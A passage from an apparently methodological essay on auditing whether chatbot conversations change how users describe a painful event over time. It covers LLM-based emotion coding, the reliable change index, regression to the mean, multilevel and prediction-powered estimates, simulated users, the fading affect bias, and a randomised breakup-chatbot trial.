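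If a language model does the rest of the coding, it should return the name of each code with its rating. Ruder and colleagues asked GPT-4 for only a list of numbers in a set order. In one version of the prompt, which also asked it to name the emotion, the error for own responsibility was 2.26 points. Answering 3 every time would never be off by more than 2 points, so some ratings may have been assigned to the wrong code.

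The model should also quote the words that support each rating. Dunivin (2024) found in *Scalable Qualitative Coding with LLMs* that GPT-4 coded passages considerably better when it had to justify its decisions. But when Sun and colleagues had models write out the reasoning of the person who experienced the event and then added it to the input, most models' appraisal ratings got worse. The generated reasoning tended to exaggerate the emotion. A short quotation gives the model less opportunity to exaggerate, and a human can check it quickly.

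The "not stated" option needs a separate test because raters in crowd-enVENT and CAREBench had to give every statement a number, so those results don't show whether models can recognise when an account contains no answer. In the sample that two people coded, the auditor should count how often the model gave a rating where both people chose "not stated". If this happens more often with July accounts than with January ones, the model could create drift in judgments the user never expressed.

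## Deciding whether a change is larger than noise

The job-loss user's valence rose from -0.6 in January to -0.2 in July, but a rise of 0.40 in one person could easily be noise. With the reliability assumed below, her score would have to change by about 0.50 before an auditor could call the change real at the usual confidence level. With 400 users, an auditor can detect a much smaller mean shift of 0.05, but can't tell which users changed.

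Noise here means anything that could make her score differ between two descriptions of the dismissal when her view of it hasn't changed. She might have been in a worse mood for one of them or left out a detail, or the model might have misclassified her tone.

### How much one person's score must change

Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, set out the standard test, the *reliable change index*, for psychotherapy research. It divides a person's change by the typical size of change that noise alone would produce:

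$$RC = \frac{x_2 - x_1}{S_{\text{diff}}} \qquad S_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{2} \times s\sqrt{1 - r}$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two scores, $s$ is the standard deviation of first scores across people, and $r$ is the reliability, meaning the correlation between two sets of scores when nobody has changed. The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because both scores contain noise. If nothing has changed, the index falls outside the range from -1.96 to 1.96 5% of the time.

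Suppose $s$ is 0.40 and $r$ is 0.80. Then $S_{\text{diff}}$ is about 0.25, and the threshold for a change is $1.96 \times 0.25$, or about 0.50. The job-loss user's index is 1.58, which is below 1.96, so her change doesn't reach the threshold. Jacobson and Truax's example has the same reliability, but their imaginary client improves by two standard deviations, which would be 0.80 on the valence scale.

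She may still have changed, even though her result falls short. Blampied (2022), in *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, calls such results "indeterminate". The 95% interval for her change runs from about -0.10 to +0.90. Some researchers use a looser cut-off of 1.645, but that would still require a change of 0.42.

The values of 0.40 and 0.80 are assumptions, and an auditor would have to measure both. Blampied stresses that the error depends on the sample as well as the scale, so the auditor can't use a figure from film reviews or diary entries. The best approach is probably to ask people like the audit's users to describe the same event twice, a few days apart, without discussing it with a chatbot in between. They may repeat themselves if the gap is too short, and their views may really change if it is too long.

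Scoring the same text several times underestimates the noise, because it leaves out all the variation in how people tell a story. Language models score the same text very consistently, with errors of perhaps 0.03 on the valence scale, which would give a threshold of only 0.08. If the true $S_{\text{diff}}$ were 0.25, an auditor using that threshold would wrongly flag about three-quarters of the users who hadn't changed.

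Questionnaire researchers make a milder version of this mistake when they estimate reliability from how well the items agree within one sitting. Ferrer-Urbina, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of false positive and false negative rates of two indices*, simulated people with no true change and calculated the index this way. With normally distributed scores and samples of 25, it wrongly flagged 14% to 30% of them. (The target was 5%, although their cut-off of 1.65 in either direction implies about 10%.)

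A single threshold also won't suit every starting score. *Including Empirical Prior Information in the Reliable Change Index* (Chalmers and Campbell, 2025) describes earlier simulations in which assuming the same measurement error at every score made the test too strict near the ends of a questionnaire's scale and too lenient in the middle. An auditor with enough repeated accounts can check whether very negative accounts need a different threshold from mild ones.

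The same formula works for appraisal ratings, but testing many of them makes a false alarm more likely. If an auditor tests eight independent ratings at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm for a user who hasn't changed is 34%. Raising the cut-off from 1.96 to about 2.73 brings that back to 5%. For a categorical code such as "main cause", the auditor can count how often people switch categories when they retell an event within a few days. If such switches are rare, the job-loss user's switch from blaming her manager to blaming herself may be better evidence of change than the shift in her valence rating.

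### What the index misses

McAleavey (2021), in *When (Not) to Rely on the Reliable Change Index*, argues that the index is the best available method in only a few situations, mainly because it is so insensitive to real change. According to a 2023 supplement to the paper, the index detects a true change equal to $S_{\text{diff}}$ only 17% of the time. When it does, the measured change averages 2.5 times the true change, because a change that size passes the threshold only when noise exaggerates it. In this audit, a true change of 0.25 would measure about 0.63 on average when detected.

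Averaging several accounts from each period makes it possible to detect smaller changes. The supplement gives the example of a boy, Mac, who measures 98 cm and later 99 cm. Based on how much repeated measurements of his classmates varied, the difference would have to be 1.39 cm to count as reliable. If someone measured him five times on each occasion, a difference of about 0.7 cm between the averages would be enough. If the job-loss user had given two accounts in January and two in July, with independent noise, the threshold would fall from 0.50 to 0.35, and an average rise of 0.40 would be large enough.

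### What 400 users can show

Noise tends to cancel out in an average. Suppose an auditor has one pair of accounts from each of 400 users, and their changes have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.40. The standard error of the mean is

$$\frac{0.40}{\sqrt{400}} = 0.02$$

so the shift is 2.5 standard errors from zero. The 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.09, which is good evidence of a small average rise.

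| True change | Chance of detecting it in one person | Chance of detecting it as the average of 400 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 5% | 71% |
| 0.10 | 7% | Over 99% |
| 0.20 | 12% | Over 99% |
| 0.40 | 35% | Over 99% |
| 0.80 | 89% | Over 99% |

Testing one person is nearly useless for detecting changes of 0.05 to 0.20, because the index flags 5% of people who haven't changed. The group test works well, but an auditor would need about 500 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.05, and about 1,000 pairs per version to compare two versions of a chatbot.

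The average can also rise while many users become more negative. In this example, the real changes have a standard deviation of about 0.31 after subtracting the noise. If they follow a bell curve, about 44% of users became more negative. The auditor can estimate that share without being able to identify which users are in it.

Trying to identify them anyway would produce many false alarms. If a provider applied the threshold of 0.50 to a million users who hadn't changed, it would flag about 25,000 as more positive and another 25,000 as more negative. If 10,000 of the million had instead become more positive by 0.40, the provider would catch about 3,500 of them. It would also wrongly flag nearly 25,000 others as more positive, so only one in eight of the users flagged as more positive would have changed that way.

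The number of flagged users is more useful than the list of their names. If 4% of a new version's users cross the threshold downwards, when noise alone should produce 2.5%, the provider has a reason to investigate. Blampied warns against judging a therapist or service on reliable change alone, and the same caution makes sense when judging a chatbot.

A provider that monitors drift continuously also needs intervals designed to stay valid however often someone checks the data, such as confidence sequences. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) explains that ordinary confidence intervals generally aren't reliable when the data determine when to stop. If the provider tested after each of ten equal batches of users and stopped at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm would be about 19% instead of 5%.

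### Accounts chosen because they are very negative

An auditor worried about distressed users might study only those whose first account was very negative. Their second accounts will tend to look better even if none of the users has changed. This is called *regression to the mean*. An extremely low score usually reflects some bad luck, such as a terrible day or a model rating that was too low, and the next score is unlikely to reflect as much.

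If nobody has changed and the average account scores $m$, the expected second score is

$$m + r(x_1 - m)$$

If the average score is -0.3 and the reliability is 0.80, users who scored -0.9 the first time will average -0.78 the second time. This rise of 0.12 is more than twice the 0.05 shift that the auditor hoped to detect. According to *Regression to the mean* (2005), the effect is larger when there is more measurement error and when researchers follow up only people selected on their first score.

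Jacobson and Truax give the same formula for estimating a person's true score. It puts the job-loss user's January valence at -0.54 instead of -0.6, so regression to the mean could explain about 0.06 of her rise.

*Statistical methods for analyzing change over time of continuous outcomes* (Bouka, Pagkalidou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 papers on methods for measuring change. Some recommended a control group. An auditor could choose one using the same cut-off, so that regression to the mean affects both groups similarly. Others recommended repeated baseline measurements, or a baseline that wasn't used to select people. If the job-loss user had described the dismissal on two days in January, the auditor could use the first account to decide whether to include her and measure drift from the second.

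Researchers also commonly adjust statistically for the first score, but this can mislead when the influence under study began before that score was taken. Four papers in the review advised against routine adjustment in that case. Chat histories will often have this problem, because a user may have talked to the chatbot for months before first describing an event.

These precautions are easy to neglect. Bouka and colleagues also examined 102 observational health studies of weight, blood pressure and similar measures, and found that researchers had tried to deal with either regression to the mean or measurement error in only four of them.

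### Several accounts from the same person

The calculation for 400 pairs is valid only if the pairs are independent. They wouldn't be if 40 users supplied ten events each, because someone who feels better about one event may also feel better about the others. With a correlation of 0.3 between the changes in one user's events, the standard error would rise from 0.02 to about 0.038. The same shift of 0.05 would then be only 1.3 standard errors from zero.

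In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) ran 14,256 simulations of people talking to a chatbot with memory, all based on the donated chat histories of 22 people. They pooled the results by person before making their main comparisons, so their effective sample was much closer to 22 than to 14,256.

Multilevel models deal with this by estimating variation between users, between events and between accounts at the same time. A simple one for valence is

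$$V_{ijt} = (a + u_i + w_{ij}) + (b + p_i + q_{ij})t + e_{ijt}$$

where $V_{ijt}$ is the valence of user $i$'s account of event $j$, $t$ months after the first account. The average starting valence is $a$ and the average monthly drift is $b$. The terms $u_i$ and $p_i$ allow each user to start at a different level and drift at a different rate, $w_{ij}$ and $q_{ij}$ do the same for each event, and $e_{ijt}$ is noise. For a group audit, the main result is $b$, with a standard error that allows for users contributing several events.

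The model can use every account, even if one user described an event twice and another described one nine times at irregular intervals. But it can't separate real differences between events ($q_{ij}$) from noise with only two accounts per event. The auditor needs a third account of at least some events, or an estimate of the noise from people who told the same story twice within a few days.

A multilevel model can also improve the estimate for one person by combining her scores with what the auditor knows about everyone else. In the example with 400 users, real differences account for 60% of the variance in measured change. The best estimate for the job-loss user is therefore

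$$0.05 + 0.6 \times (0.40 - 0.05) = 0.26$$

with a 95% interval from about -0.12 to +0.64. If her change came from the same bell curve as the others, there is about a 91% chance that she really became more positive. That is more informative than "indeterminate", though it still leaves considerable doubt.

The estimate will be less accurate for someone unlike the group. Chalmers and Campbell tested a related method on simulated questionnaires and found that it generally gave fewer false alarms and detected more real changes. It also slightly biased the estimates for people who hadn't changed, because it pulled those estimates towards the group's average change.

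### Correcting the model's scores with human coding

A larger sample reduces random noise but not systematic error. If a language model scores later accounts 0.03 too high because it is biased toward reading stories as ending well, the estimated change from a million pairs will be precise but still 0.03 too high. The auditor can estimate this error by having people score a random sample of pairs.

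*Prediction-powered inference* is a way to combine the two sets of scores. *PERRY* (2025) gives the basic estimator, which for drift is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} m_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i - m_i)$$

The first term is the model's average drift over $N$ pairs that only the model has scored. The second is the average gap between the human drift $h$ and the model's drift $m$ over $n$ pairs that both have scored.

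Suppose the model's scores give a mean drift of 0.08 across 10,000 pairs. On another 200 pairs, scored by both people and the model, the human scores average 0.03 lower, so the corrected estimate is 0.05. If the differences between the human and model scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, the 95% interval is about 0.02 to 0.08. The 200 human scores alone would give an interval about twice as wide, which could easily include zero.

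A variant in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) multiplies the model's scores by a weight in both terms. If the model is poor, the auditor can lower the weight and rely more on the human scores. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the model's scores are biased.

The main requirement is a properly drawn sample. Some related methods allow certain pairs a higher chance of selection, but *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) notes that one of them requires every pair's chance to be known and well above zero. An auditor who sent people only the most interesting pairs would break this rule. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) deliberately sends people more items from the groups where the model is least reliable, then reweights the results. An audit could do the same for users whose slang or humour the model often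 misreads.

The correction makes the result agree with the human coders' ratings, but the coders may also misjudge the user. If enough users agree to rate their own accounts on both dates, the auditor can use their ratings instead of the coders' to estimate drift in what users report feeling.

### Testing the audit with planted changes

All these calculations could be right and the audit could still fail, for example because the matching software discards the accounts that changed most. The auditor can test the whole process by planting changes of a known size:

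1. Collect pairs of accounts that people wrote a few days apart, with their permission to edit and use them.
2. Leave some pairs alone. In the others, edit the second account to shift its valence by a set amount, such as 0.10 or 0.40, or to change one appraisal.
3. Have people who don't know the purpose of the edits score the accounts before and after editing, to confirm the size of the shift.
4. Mix the pairs into the real data and run the full audit, including matching, without telling the coders which pairs are planted.
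5. Compare what the audit reports with the known changes.

An edit for blame might change "It was unfair" to "I had stopped trying" but keep the phone call and the two months' pay the same. The unedited pairs should also get some harmless rewording, because otherwise the audit might pass just by detecting that someone had edited the text. It is safer to have people make the edits, or at least a different model from the one doing the scoring.

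The auditor uses the unchanged pairs to check for false alarms. With a 5% error rate, the audit should flag about 20 out of 400, and anything from 12 to 28 would be unsurprising. If it flags 60, the threshold is too low. Pairs of identical texts would make this test too easy, because they lack the normal variation between one telling and the next.

The edited pairs show how much change the audit misses. If the average measured shift is 0.12 when the planted shift was 0.20, the scores understate change, and a small result in the real data may deserve more attention. The auditor should report the results separately for each type and size of edit, because an audit could detect changes in mood well but be poor at detecting changes in blame.

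Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues used the same logic with simulated numbers, adding changes of known size and counting how many the index missed. With normally distributed scores and samples of 25, it missed between 27% and 55% of changes of 1.1 standard deviations. A change of that size would be 0.44 on the valence scale, slightly more than the job-loss user's rise.

### Why simulated users are a poor substitute

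Users simulated by language models seem to get over their problems far too quickly, although simulation would be much cheaper and would let an auditor generate months of conversation overnight.

*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared human conversations about depression with simulations by seven language models, each in two set-ups. Another model played the counsellor. The researchers sorted each patient message into the problem, transition or change stage described in the previous section, and separately labelled it positive, negative or neutral.

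Simulated patients moved on from describing the problem by around their third turn, and their positive messages increased rapidly by the fourth. Over 40% of the human patients were still describing the problem throughout the first 16 turns. Their negative feeling declined gradually, and roughly 30% to 50% of them were neutral at any given turn. The simulated patients averaged 64 to 319 words per message, compared with 18 for the human patients.

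The human conversations came from actors and crowdworkers, so real therapy might look different. The automatic labels were reasonably accurate, matching the majority view of mental health professionals 80% of the time for stages and 85% for valence.

An auditor who used simulated users to estimate normal drift would probably expect too much recovery, and might conclude that a chatbot was hindering real people's recovery. Simulated patients also varied less than human ones in the range of words they used. If their accounts are similarly uniform, the auditor would underestimate the noise and set the threshold too low.

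Basing simulations on real people doesn't necessarily solve this. Min and colleagues built their simulated users from at least six months of each person's chat history. In a blind test, reviewers judged that simulated messages fit the person's profile 87.9% of the time, compared with 88.0% for the person's real messages. But a simulated user can match a person in a single message much more easily than it can change as that person would over six months.

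Min and colleagues say that simulations are much better for auditing what an AI system would do than what a person would do. They inserted a mental health crisis after 30 of 60 sessions and compared the chatbot's later advice with its advice in similar, calmer parts of the same simulated history. The chatbot gave advice too early 7.4% of the time in the crisis conversations and 2.3% of the time in the calmer ones. An auditor could insert the job loss in the same way and count how often the chatbot brings it up again or calls it "a push you needed".

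## How accounts change without an AI system

The job-loss user would probably have described her dismissal less negatively by July even if she had never used a chatbot. Bad memories usually become less painful over time, and people often find something good in them. In one study, people's feelings about rejections, failures and similar events rose by an average of 0.34 on the valence scale, nearly as much as her 0.40. But when researchers score the words people use to retell an event, the average change is much smaller and sometimes zero. An auditor who subtracted 0.34 from the change in a text score could therefore wrongly conclude that a harmless chatbot was keeping people from feeling better.

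### Bad feelings fade more than good ones

Negative feelings about past events tend to fade faster and further than positive ones, a pattern psychologists call the *fading affect bias*. Hoehne and Zimprich (2024), in *Predicting the likelihood and amount of fading, fixed, flourishing, and flexible positive and negative affect*, asked 117 young adults for memories of events more than a year old. The memories covered eight kinds of pleasant event, such as falling in love, and eight kinds of unpleasant event, such as being lied to. Participants rated their positive and negative feelings separately from 1 to 7, once for how they had felt at the time and once for how they felt now. They also said whether their feelings had switched from negative to positive or the other way round.

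| What happened to the feeling | Negative feeling | Positive feeling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faded | 30% | 12% |
| Stayed the same | 47% | 50% |
| Grew stronger | 10% | 34% |
| Switched to the opposite | 13% | 4% |

Both columns cover all 1,748 memories, including those of parties and first meetings that involved little negative feeling to begin with. Even so, feelings often stayed the same. If a user's account stays just as negative, that alone is weak evidence that a chatbot kept it that way.

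For the unpleasant events, average negative feeling fell from 5.92 to 4.63 and average positive feeling rose from 1.32 to 2.06. Rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 and subtracting negative from positive gives a valence of -0.77 at the time and -0.43 now. This is the rise of 0.34, and more than a third of it came from added good feeling. (The paper also gives some standard deviations above 3, which is the most a seven-point scale allows, so an auditor should recalculate these figures from the public dataset before relying on them.)

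The same researchers later found the pattern in a much larger and older group. For *Evidence for a fading affect bias in subjectively assessed affect changes* (2025), 2,163 adults aged 18 to 98 each described up to three good and three bad events. According to their ratings, negative feeling had faded for 40% of the bad events and grown stronger for 7%. When the researchers asked directly whether the feeling had changed, participants said it had faded for 31% and grown stronger for 14%.

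The share that got worse probably doubled because of the scale. People gave the bad events an average initial rating of 6.25 out of 7, so many ratings had no room to rise. A text score has the same problem. If a model scores the January account at -0.95, the July score can hardly go lower even if the account is worse. An auditor looking for harm should check how many first accounts score that close to the bottom.

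### Ratings from memory and ratings made on the day

In both studies, people rated their original feelings from memory, often years later. If they exaggerated how bad they had felt, some of the apparent fading would not be real.

A diary study by Ritchie and colleagues avoided this problem. Participants listed pleasant and unpleasant events each day, rated them that day, predicted how they would feel in two weeks, and rated them again two weeks later (Crawford and Marsh, 2023, *Time heals all wounds?*). The bias remained after the researchers accounted for the predictions. According to Hoehne and Zimprich, the diaries also showed that ratings from memory made the bias look smaller than it was.

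Crawford and Marsh found that people expect good feelings to fade faster than bad ones. Bad feelings actually fade faster, so people don't seem to be simply reporting what they expect, either.

### Why the auditor needs the January text

People remember what happened better than they remember how they felt about it. Habermas and Berger (2011), in *Retelling everyday emotional events*, cite two studies that found this by questioning people repeatedly about major public events. The psychologist Linda Levine and colleagues, who ran one of the studies, attribute this to people partly reconstructing an old feeling from how they judge the event now. Someone who now sees being fired as a push they needed will tend to remember being less upset than they were.

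Suppose the auditor has lost the January account and asks the user in July how she felt at the time. If thinking of the event as "a push I needed" leads her to recall her feelings as having a valence of -0.4 instead of -0.6, the auditor will find a rise of 0.2 and miss half the drift. The error could also go the other way, since someone proud of recovering might exaggerate how bad things were.

Her July description of her January feelings is still useful, as long as the auditor treats it as evidence of how she remembered them in July. Comparing it with what she wrote in January would show whether her memory of those feelings has changed too.

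### How stories change when people repeat them

People's feelings about an event can fade without much change in the words they use to describe it. Habermas and Berger asked 30 young women in Germany to tell an interviewer about five events from the past week, one each for anger, sadness, anxiety, pride and happiness. Three months later, the women told the same stories to a different interviewer, who didn't know the first versions.

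The negative stories now tended to end more positively, but the positive stories did not. The women also said they were coping better with the events, except for a few with continuing problems such as a stalker. The stories weren't significantly shorter, and emotion words made up about the same share of them as before, so an auditor who counted only emotion words could easily have missed the change.

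One woman had found her father drunk after he had been sober for two years. In her first account, she described the argument that followed, in which she cried and asked him why he had started drinking again. Three months later she was still sad, but she told it as a finished story. She left out the argument, said that finding him drunk had made her "terribly sad" and ended with "That was it."

Retelling a story after a few days seems to have even less effect on its tone. Otenen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Potentially therapeutic effects of telling and retelling meaningful life stories*, had 229 Americans write about a meaningful event and then write about it again an average of 3.5 days later. A dictionary-based program scored the stories from -1 to +1. The average was 0.58 the first time and 0.56 the second, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet the writers themselves reported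 less happiness, sadness, surprise, disgust and amusement about the events. (The researchers analysed each emotion only in memories where it was rated above average, so some of the drop may be regression to the mean.)

Over many years, stories can also become more negative. Martin, Kemper and colleagues (2023), in *Lifespan effects of current age and of age at the time of remembered events*, analysed 698 life stories that 172 people told at four-year intervals, some of them over 16 years. The researchers found no overall trend within individuals, but the stories of middle-aged and older people became more negative by about 0.01 a year on a scale from -1 to +1. They had expected the stories to become more positive with age.

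This doesn't show that old events became painful again, because each story covered a whole life and a later one could include new illnesses and deaths. Martin and colleagues also excluded passages in which something bad turned good, about 6% of the total, and much of the improvement in people's accounts may appear in those passages. Still, an auditor shouldn't assume that everyone's account of the past grows steadily more positive. Köber and Habermas point out that people revise their life stories when new things happen to them or when they come to see themselves differently, and neither kind of change has to be for the better.

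### What telling someone does

The retelling effect is hard to measure because people choose what to talk about. In Hoehne and Zimprich's study of 117 young adults, the odds that positive feeling about an event had grown, rather than stayed the same, were 1.5 times as high for each standard deviation increase in how much people talked about it. The study found no clear link between talking and negative feeling.

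Earlier research by Skowronski and colleagues found that telling others about bad events made the negative feeling fade more. Hoehne and Zimprich think the disagreement comes from the rating scale. Skowronski's team used a single scale from unpleasant to pleasant, which can't distinguish fading hurt from added comfort. Hoehne and Zimprich's separate scales are more convincing, though neither result is conclusive. In a previous study, Hoehne found that bad memories were less likely to fade if people often shared them, perhaps because people keep talking about what still upsets them.

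Thinking about an event often, as opposed to talking about it, was associated with more persistent negative feeling. For each standard deviation increase in how often people recalled an event, the odds that negative feeling had faded were 28% lower and the odds that it had grown were 38% higher. It is again unclear which caused which. But if recalling a bad event does stop the feeling from fading, a chatbot that brings up the dismissal every week could do harm even without interpreting it.

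Listeners also affect how people describe their past. Hoehne and Zimprich cite work suggesting that listeners help mainly by encouraging positive feelings, rather than by reducing negative ones. A friend who says "at least you're out of there" offers an interpretation, just as a chatbot might. If the job-loss user heard it from her sister first, her July account would contain a new interpretation that did not come from the chatbot.

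People also adapt a story to its audience and purpose. The job-loss user wrote her July account while asking for help with an application, and "a push I needed" is the sort of thing applicants say to employers. She might have told her sister the same evening that she was still furious. An auditor should therefore record what the user was trying to do in each conversation and, where possible, compare accounts given for similar purposes.

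Putting an event into words can change how people describe it even when they write privately. In *expressive writing*, a technique associated with the psychologist James Pennebaker, people write about their deepest thoughts and feelings on an upsetting subject, usually for 15 to 20 minutes on several days. Habermas and Berger conclude from this and other research that people may cope better with a traumatic event if they face the emotion and increasingly interpret the event as they retell it. So if a user writes "because" and "I realise now" more often in July, the auditor can't assume that she learned to do so from the chatbot, since she might have done the same in a notebook.

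### Looking for something good in a bad memory

A short exercise in finding the positive side of a bad memory can change how people describe it two months later. Speer, Ibrahim and colleagues (2021) tested this on people's own memories in *Finding positive meaning in memories of negative events adaptively updates memory*. Most research on controlling memories has instead used lists of words or pictures, according to *Controlling unwanted memories* (Bachfischer and Harris, 2025).

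In the first experiment, 102 people each wrote about 12 bad memories. The researchers then asked one group to describe something positive about each memory, such as what they had learned from it. A second group described what made it bad, a third gave neutral details such as the date and place, and a fourth did an unrelated task with arrows. A week later, everyone wrote about the same memories again. Feelings improved most in the positive group, by 0.64 to 0.81 standard deviations more than in the others. The group that described what made the memories bad did no worse than the neutral group, but with about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small difference.

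The second experiment is closer to an audit because it lasted longer and raters scored the text. Of 91 people, 46 looked for positive meaning in ten bad memories and 45 simply recalled them. Raters who didn't know the group assignments judged how positive the written accounts were. Both groups' accounts became more positive after a week and after two months, but the accounts of the group that looked for positive meaning changed more. At two months, the difference between the groups was 0.53 standard deviations for feelings and 0.43 for the text.

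If the changes varied as much as in the previous section's example of 400 users, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations would be 0.17 on the valence scale. The true figure is probably lower, because the researchers averaged ten memories per person, and averages vary less than single accounts.

After two months, people in the positive group still reported 73% of the details in their first accounts, compared with 80% in the other group. The positive group's new accounts contained only about a tenth of what they had written when looking for the positive side. An auditor searching a user's later words for a chatbot's framing should therefore expect to find only fragments of it, and finding none wouldn't prove that the framing had no effect.

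The timing of the measurement may also matter. In a third experiment, with 72 people, feelings improved when the researchers tested people a day after the exercise but not shortly after it. Speer and colleagues suggest that recalling a memory opens it to change for some hours before it settles again. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the exercise's effect did not differ significantly across the three groups (p = .18). But if they are right, an auditor who looks only at the end of a conversation could miss a change that appears the next day.

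Chatbots, friends and therapists also ask "What did you learn from this?" When the chatbot asks it, any resulting drift is system influence. The control group in the second experiment gives a rough idea of what happens without the question, but everyone in that group also recalled the memories, so their improvement combines the effects of time and retelling.

### Grief, trauma, depression and therapy

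People who discuss painful events with a chatbot may be more distressed than these volunteers, and distress seems to slow the fading. Hoehne and Zimprich cite studies in which the fading affect bias was weaker in people with low mood or anxiety. *Thinking about negative life events as a mediator between depression and fading affect bias* examines whether frequent thoughts about bad events partly explain this. Auditors who took their baseline from contented students could therefore mistakenly attribute depressed users' slower recovery to the chatbot.

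By rough estimates from clinical research, about half of people with untreated depression recover within a year, and somewhat under half of those with post-traumatic stress disorder recover over a few years without specific treatment. After a bereavement, about one adult in ten develops severe grief that doesn't ease in the usual way.

Recovery rates for depression measure the share of people whose symptoms have fallen below a threshold, so an auditor can't convert them into valence scores. Someone can recover from depression and still describe a death as sadly as before. The rates are more useful for forming comparison groups, since an auditor who knows which users are depressed can compare them with other depressed people.

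For people in therapy, an account may get longer and more painful before it gets better. Habermas and Berger describe a model by Stiles and colleagues in which a client at first avoids the experience, then tells it at length with full emotional force, and finally needs to mention it only briefly. Early in this process, a fall in valence could be a sign of progress. The model fits serious events better than everyday ones, which people can usually talk about straight away.

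The therapy messages that Vartiainen and colleagues analysed became less negative over time but not clearly more positive, whereas the memories in Hoehne and Zimprich's study became both less negative and more positive. But the messages covered every subject, so they don't show how anyone's account of a particular event changed.

### The age of the event

Most fading seems to happen early. Hoehne and Zimprich cite a study by Gibbons and colleagues that, according to its title, found the fading affect bias begins within 12 hours and persists for three months. They also cite evidence that the bias grows as events get older but is smaller for events from very long ago. In *Grief and Avoidant Death Attitudes Combine to Predict the Fading Affect Bias*, feelings about unpleasant events had faded by an average of 1.51 points, compared with 0.83 for pleasant events, and feelings about older unpleasant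 events had faded more than feelings about newer ones.

The expected drift therefore depends on how old the event was at the first account, as well as on the time between accounts. A simple curve shows how much this could matter. Suppose valence starts at $V_0$ and approaches a final level $V_\infty$, with half of the remaining gap closing every $h$ months:

$$V(t) = V_\infty + (V_0 - V_\infty) \times 2^{-t/h}$$

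With invented values of $V_0 = -0.8$, $V_\infty = -0.2$ and $h = 6$, $V$ will rise by 0.30 over the next six months for someone who first describes the event on the day it happens, but by only 0.005 for someone who first describes it three years later. An auditor who expected the same drift from both would be badly wrong about at least one.

Real recoveries are less smooth. An anniversary, a court case or a chance meeting with the old manager can bring the feeling back. But the example is a good reason to match users by how long ago the event happened before comparing them.

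### What an auditor can subtract

An auditor should subtract a baseline only if it measures the same thing as the audit. Hoehne and Zimprich's 0.34 is a measure of remembered and present feelings, so it can't be subtracted from a change in text scores. The closest figure for text comes from the Hippocorpus stories that Sap and colleagues collected, in which retellings some months later were 0.07 standard deviations more positive. That is about 0.03 on the valence scale, using the standard deviation of 0.40 assumed earlier.

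| Source of the figure | Usual direction and speed | Exceptions | Can it become a text score? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feelings about bad events (Hoehne and Zimprich) | Up 0.34 over more than a year | Events people often think about; distressed people | No, people rated their feelings, partly from memory |
| Retelling after some months (Sap and colleagues) | Up about 0.03 | Good and bad events mixed | Yes, roughly |
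| Retelling after days (Otenen and colleagues) | No clear change (0.58 to 0.56) | Mostly positive stories | Yes, for the same scoring program |
| Retelling bad events after three months (Habermas and Berger) | More positive endings | Continuing problems | Only if the auditor codes endings the same way |
| Looking for positive meaning (Speer and colleagues) | Up by perhaps 0.17 at most after two months, compared with simple recall | Possibly no effect on the same day | Roughly, as an upper limit |
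| Whole life stories in middle and old age (Martin and colleagues) | Down about 0.01 a year | No overall trend across all ages | No, later stories include new events |
| Therapy messages (Vartiainen and colleagues) | Less negative, not clearly more positive | Accounts may get worse first | No, they cover all subjects |
| Clinical recovery | About half of people with untreated depression within a year | Long-lasting grief or trauma | No, it counts diagnoses |

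The figure of 0.03 is probably too low for the job-loss user, because Hippocorpus includes weddings and births as well as bad events, and happy stories have less room to improve. An auditor can get a better estimate by scoring both versions of only the stories about bad events with the audit's own model and grouping the results by how old the event was. This estimate would combine natural change with the effect of retelling, because the writers retold their stories, though without a chatbot.

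## Telling the system's influence from natural change

The best way to measure how much a chatbot changes people's accounts is to randomly assign who uses it. Natural change should then be the same in both groups on average, so a lasting difference between them points to the chatbot. In a trial with people getting over breakups, for example, users were much less distressed a month after one session with a chatbot, but people who hadn't used it had improved about three-quarters as much.

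That trial couldn't separate the effect of what the chatbot said from the effect of simply telling the story, but a trial with four groups could. Auditors who have only old chat logs must rely on weaker comparisons, and no method can prove what caused a particular user's account to change.

### One session about a breakup

In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 254 adults in the US and Britain to either a session with a chatbot called *overit* or a survey. The session usually took about 20 minutes. The chatbot, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked about the breakup, looked for a "limiting belief" such as "I'm not good enough", questioned the evidence for it and deliberately offered other frames for explaining what had happened.

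Participants filled in a 16-item questionnaire about breakup distress at the start and a week later. The researchers then added another follow-up, after 36 days on average. Both groups began with average scores of about 35 or 36.

| | Chatbot | Survey only | Difference | Difference as a share of the chatbot group's fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in distress after 7 days | 9.23 | 3.68 | 5.55 | 60% |
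| Fall in distress after about a month | 9.84 | 7.26 | 2.58 | 26% |

The last column estimates how much of the chatbot users' improvement the session caused. An auditor who compared only their scores before and after the session would have credited the chatbot with all of it. Judging by the researchers' confidence intervals, the session's share could be anywhere from about 33% to 83% after a week and from 5% to 54% after a month.

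The gap narrowed because the survey group caught up, while the chatbot group kept its gains. Menzel and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have sped up recovery without changing where people ended up. If so, detecting its influence depends heavily on when the second account is collected. A chatbot could change the job-loss user's account in February and leave no detectable difference by July, because she would have reached the same view by then without it.

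The survey group's fall of 3.68 points probably isn't all due to healing. The breakups had happened 17.8 months earlier on average, yet this group improved more in the first week than in the following month. Some people may have signed up when they felt unusually bad, or answered differently because they had seen the questionnaire before. This applies to both groups, so the comparison is still valid, but an auditor shouldn't use the 3.68 points as a rate of natural change.

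### People who dropped out

After a week, 34.7% of the chatbot group and 30.8% of the survey group didn't answer the questionnaire. The similar rates are reassuring, but different kinds of people may have left each group. For example, some people might have quit because they found the chatbot's questions painful, and the survey group wasn't asked those questions.

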